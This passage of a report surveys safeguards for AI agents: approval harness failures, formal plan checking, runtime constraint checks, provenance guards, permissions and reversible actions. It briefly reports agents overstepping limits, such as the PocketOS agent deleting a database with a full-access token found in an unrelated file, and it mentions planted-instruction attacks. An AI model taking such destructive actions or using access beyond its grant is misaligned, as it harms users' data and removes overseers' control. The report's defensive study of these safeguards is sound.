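| Harness (Google ADK) | User approves two cancellations in one combined reply | The harness carried out only one of the two, in all nine cases |
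| Harness (CrewAI) | Job resumes after a pause for approval | The harness omitted 336 of 672 approved actions |
| Workflow (n8n) | User rejects an action in one of 59 public workflows | Four workflows carried it out anyway |

CrewAI had recorded the approvals but didn't put the approved steps back in its queue. After the researchers repaired that part of the code, it completed all 672. The original failure rate of one half depends on the combinations they chose to test, so it doesn't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. Three of the four faulty n8n workflows ran the action without checking whether the user had clicked Approve or Reject. The models' result is reassuring but doesn't prove they are safe. Each model was tested on 100 rejections, so its true rate of ignoring them could be as high as 3.7 percent.

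Even a perfect record of individual approvals can miss a violation that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to email a file. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the agent built the file from raw data that the user had restricted at the start. The approval prompt for the email shows nothing wrong. The proposed remedy is for the software to record where each file came from, without relying on the agent's account.

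### Checking a plan against a formal model

A program can check whether a plan would work before anyone approves it, provided someone has written down what each action requires and changes. This description, called a planning model, contains the possible states of the world, the available actions, a starting state s₀ and a set of goal states G. A function γ gives the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is impossible in s.

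For a plan with actions a₁ to a_T, the program calculates s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) for each step in order. The plan is valid if every action a_t can be applied in s_{t−1} and the final state s_T is in G.

A simple model of the archiving job could contain three actions:

| Action | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy an account | The account is in the live system | The archive contains a copy |
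| Compare the copy | The archive contains a copy | The copy counts as verified |
| Delete the original | The copy is verified and no invoice is unpaid | The account leaves the live system |

An existing program, VAL, can check the agent's plan against a model of its actions, which developers usually write in a language called PDDL. If the model requires a verified copy before deletion, and the plan is to copy and then delete, VAL stops at the deletion and reports that the copy isn't verified.

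If a plan passes the check, carrying it out exactly will reach the written goal, as long as the model describes the software correctly, the starting state is right and nothing else interferes. This guarantee applies to each plan, whereas KnowNo's statistical guarantee limits only the average failure rate. The check takes little compute, but someone has to write the model, and a small firm is unlikely to have one for its client database.

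*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) used this kind of check to measure how often language models plan correctly. Its 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning hospital patients to beds, were written in ordinary English, each with a hidden PDDL model. Ten had no solution. In the offline test, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online test, an agent acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the run.

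| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,200 | 600 |
| Best result on the 40 solvable tasks | 77.5 percent | 40 percent |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 runs | 10 of 120 runs |

Both of the best results came from GPT-4o. The online test was no harder than the offline one, because the agents could have read the whole task, written a plan and then followed it. But they checked the current state before only 7.3 percent of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. Impossible actions accounted for 84 percent of the failed online runs on solvable tasks.

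Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review each action, didn't reduce these errors. The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest using a formal checker to block impossible actions instead, but they didn't test whether agents would then recover.

The researchers ran each configuration once and tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They excluded models trained for long reasoning, so current models may do much better. In 360 runs on unsolvable tasks, the systems recognised that the task was impossible only 32 times. This is still a concern for clarification loops, because a user who asked for something impossible would usually have received a plan to approve.

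### What a proof leaves out

A formal check compares the plan with a written goal, not with what the user wants. Suppose the goal says that no account closed in calendar year 2025 may remain in the live system. If the user meant the financial year, the program can prove that a plan reaches this goal, and the agent will still archive the wrong accounts. A missing constraint causes the same problem. If nobody wrote that the firm must keep its original records, a plan that deletes them is valid.

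Someone who knows the intent therefore has to confirm the specification. The agent could translate the formal goal into plain English and ask the user to confirm it, much as Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool translated code. Because the proof already shows that the steps reach the goal, the user can concentrate on whether the goal is the right one.

The written actions may also differ from what the real software does. In the model above, deleting an account removes only that account. If the database also deletes contacts shared with open accounts, a proof that is correct for the model doesn't hold for the database.

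Users judge a plan by their own, usually unwritten, idea of what each action does. A user who believes that the export tool copies every attachment will approve a plan to export the accounts and delete the originals, even if the tool skips large attachments and the plan can't work as intended. Participants in He and colleagues' currency task made a similar mistake when they trusted a plan that put two transactions into one step.

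Planning researchers have studied differences between a system's model of a task and a person's under the name model reconciliation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) consider a person who finds a system's plan puzzling because of such differences. The system explains the plan by telling the person about the differences that matter, ideally as few as possible, until the plan also makes sense in the person's model.

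A plan that looks right and can't work is the opposite problem, and whether an explanation can help depends on what the agent knows.

| Plan works in the user's model | Plan works in the agent's model | Plan works in reality | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The user may reject a good plan unless the agent explains it |
| Yes | No | No | The agent can warn the user before approval |
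| Yes | Yes | No | The user and the agent agree on a plan that fails |

In the second case, a useful restatement would include the fact the user doesn't know: "The export tool skips large attachments, so I can't archive five of these accounts completely." To choose that fact, the agent has to estimate what the user believes.

In the third case, agreement provides no protection. The Gemini CLI user and his agent apparently both assumed that the new folder existed, so comparing their models would have revealed no difference.

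### Checking constraints while the plan runs

Without a formal model, an agent can still check each step against a list of constraints in ordinary language. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, built a system that does this:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the constraints that a correct solution must meet, one condition at a time. The user can add others.
2. Software breaks the plan into steps and looks for a few reserved words, such as IF for a condition and FORALL for an action that applies to every item on a list.
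3. The system carries out a step by asking the language model, running code or calling a tool.
4. It picks the constraints relevant to that step. One model call judges whether the output violates any of them and explains why, and another reviews the explanation and gives a verdict.
5. If the output fails, the system tries the step again with the explanation in view.

The researchers observed that language models told to do something for every item often do it for only some. The word FORALL addresses this by making the software work through the list one item at a time, although a language model still has to identify the list.

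On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, RunAgent got 81.1 percent right, compared with 75.4 percent without constraint checking. GPT-4o, the model inside RunAgent, scored 58.3 percent when it solved the problems directly and 46.9 percent when it had to follow a written plan without RunAgent. Most of RunAgent's advantage therefore came from parts of the system other than the constraint checks. Software control of the steps probably contributed, as it did on the household tasks in Oota and colleagues' test.

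The results on trip planning were much weaker. RunAgent raised GPT-4o's score from 3.1 to 14.7 percent, but Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 34.8 percent without it.

RunAgent gives no formal guarantee that its output satisfies the constraints. Language models write the constraints, choose which ones apply and check whether the output meets them, so each stage can miss a violation. If a step keeps failing, the system eventually accepts a plain answer from a fallback model and moves on without checking it. That makes sense for a puzzle, where any answer is better than none, but an agent about to delete records should stop instead.

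The checks also come after the step, which is too late for a deletion. For the archiving job, the harness could run a fixed test before each deletion, such as checking that the account has no unpaid invoice. This would guarantee that no account is deleted if it fails the test, as long as the invoice data are correct and don't change between the test and the deletion. Each extra check takes time and either model calls or programming work. A limit that neither the user nor the model thought of will still be missing from the list, as in AM-Bench.

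### Tracing actions to the user's words

Another approach asks whether anything in the conversation justifies an action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which examines each proposed tool call before it runs. It makes three checks:

- The tool must suit the task. If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money fails.
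- The values must come from the request or from earlier results. An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30, but the guard accepts values it can work out, such as two months' rent at $850 a month.
- No other reasonable action may fit the request equally well. If the user writes "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so the guard blocks the payment and the agent can ask.

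Language models make these judgements too. For the last check, the guard hides the proposed action from the model, because a model that sees the action might just produce reasons to support it. With the archiving instruction, the model should detect that "last year" could mean either the calendar year or the financial year.

The researchers compared the guard with a single prompt that asked a model whether the action was misaligned, meaning it departed from the user's intent. The table shows averages across 11 models.

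| | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, mostly vague requests (148 runs) | 44.3 percent | 2.1 percent |
| Misaligned runs missed, office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4 percent | 18.7 percent |
| Correct runs stopped needlessly (34 runs) | 10.9 percent | 14.5 percent |
| Successful office runs stopped (326 runs) | 31.2 percent | 13.0 percent |

The guard is clearly good at noticing vague requests, but its advantage on office tasks is less consistent. With GPT-5, for example, it missed 7.4 percent of the misaligned runs, compared with 2.3 percent for the single prompt. The increase in needless stops was not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase. Some stops in the successful office runs may have been justified, because an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what a vague request means.

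These error rates were measured on two sets of tasks and are not guarantees. If the models applied all three checks perfectly, every action that passed would have support in the conversation and no reasonable alternative. Even then, the guard would not cover text the agent composes, such as the body of an email, because that text has no single source to trace it to.

The guard also takes the purpose of each action from the agent's own plan. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a credential mismatch. If its plan had included "delete the faulty staging volume", the deletion tool would have suited that purpose, and the volume's identifier might have come from an earlier result, so the first two checks could have passed an action that nobody had requested. She and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned plan can justify an action.

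The guard adds moderate expense and delay. It made an average of 3.6 model calls per case, which together cost about one cent with the commercial models priced in the study. One fast model took 2.9 seconds per case, and a smaller one on a local machine took 7.5. The guard skips tools that only read information because they carry much less risk, so developers have to label correctly which tools change something.

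### Permissions the model can't override

Software outside the model can enforce a limit whatever the model does, unlike a prohibition in the prompt. In OpenClaw, an administrator can list the programs an agent may run and restrict the arguments it may give them. The machine that would run the command checks it against the list. If the harness and the machine have different rules, the stricter rules apply. If nobody is available to answer a request for approval, the command is refused by default.

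Such a rule doesn't depend on the context window. Compaction may have removed Summer Yue's order to wait for her approval, but it couldn't have removed a permission setting on the machine.

The rules guarantee only that the agent can't take a forbidden action through the route they control. OpenClaw's command approvals, for example, don't cover an agent that deletes emails through a separate email service. The guarantee also fails if the agent can change the rules or get wider access elsewhere, such as through the full-access token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file.

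Broad rules can allow more than the administrator intended. An administrator may allow Python because one safe script needs it, but Python can run almost any code. OpenClaw lets the administrator restrict the rule to that script. However, other scripts can still run if an older rule that allows Python with any arguments remains on the list.

A stricter design also checks where the details of an action came from. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) mainly addresses attackers who plant instructions in emails or web pages that an agent reads. Before an action runs, the host software checks that the action, its protected details and its effects are all authorised for the same request. It then uses up the permission, so the agent needs a new one to repeat the action.

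For the archiving job, the safest arrangement is probably to give the agent a database login that can read the live accounts and write to the archive but can't delete anything. Once the user has seen the comparison results, the system can grant it permission to delete the accounts on the verified list. This takes more work to set up, and tight permissions will sometimes block a legitimate step.

Permissions also can't replace agreement about the task. An agent whose login lets it archive any closed account can still archive accounts from the wrong year. Permissions limit how far a mistake can spread, but they don't ensure that the agent chooses the right accounts.

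### Making actions reversible

Some mistakes will get past every check, but they do less damage when the agent's actions are reversible. Reversibility lowers the loss in the ask-or-act rule (from 600 minutes to 5 in the archiving example) and lets the agent repair more of its failed steps.

Software can make an action reversible in several ways. A database can group changes into a transaction, which it either completes as a whole or cancels. Software can also mark data as deleted and remove it only after a waiting period. Railway now waits 48 hours when an agent deletes a volume through its API. Or the software can take a snapshot before the agent starts.

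*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a related idea to improve approval. The system runs a coding agent's command and records its effects before a language model reviews both. If the reviewer allows the command, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, it tells the agent why and asks for a safer alternative. The reviewer no longer has to predict what the command will do, but it does have to look for delayed effects, such as something set to run the next time the software starts.

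A saved copy guarantees that someone can restore the earlier state only if the copy is complete, the agent can't delete it and nobody waits too long. The guarantee covers only the system that made the copy. A database can undo its own changes, but it can't recall an email or make someone forget private information. The agent should leave actions that can't be undone until last and ask for explicit confirmation before taking them.

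Restoring a system can itself cause losses. If the firm restores a week-old snapshot to recover five accounts, it loses every payment staff have entered since. Restoring individual records avoids this, but someone has to know which records the agent damaged. Keeping deleted data also takes storage, and a firm may have promised a client that it would erase the data.

A waiting period helps only if someone discovers the mistake before the period ends. Neither a 48-hour delay nor a backup that the firm keeps for 90 days will help a user who learns from a tax inspector two years later that five accounts are missing.
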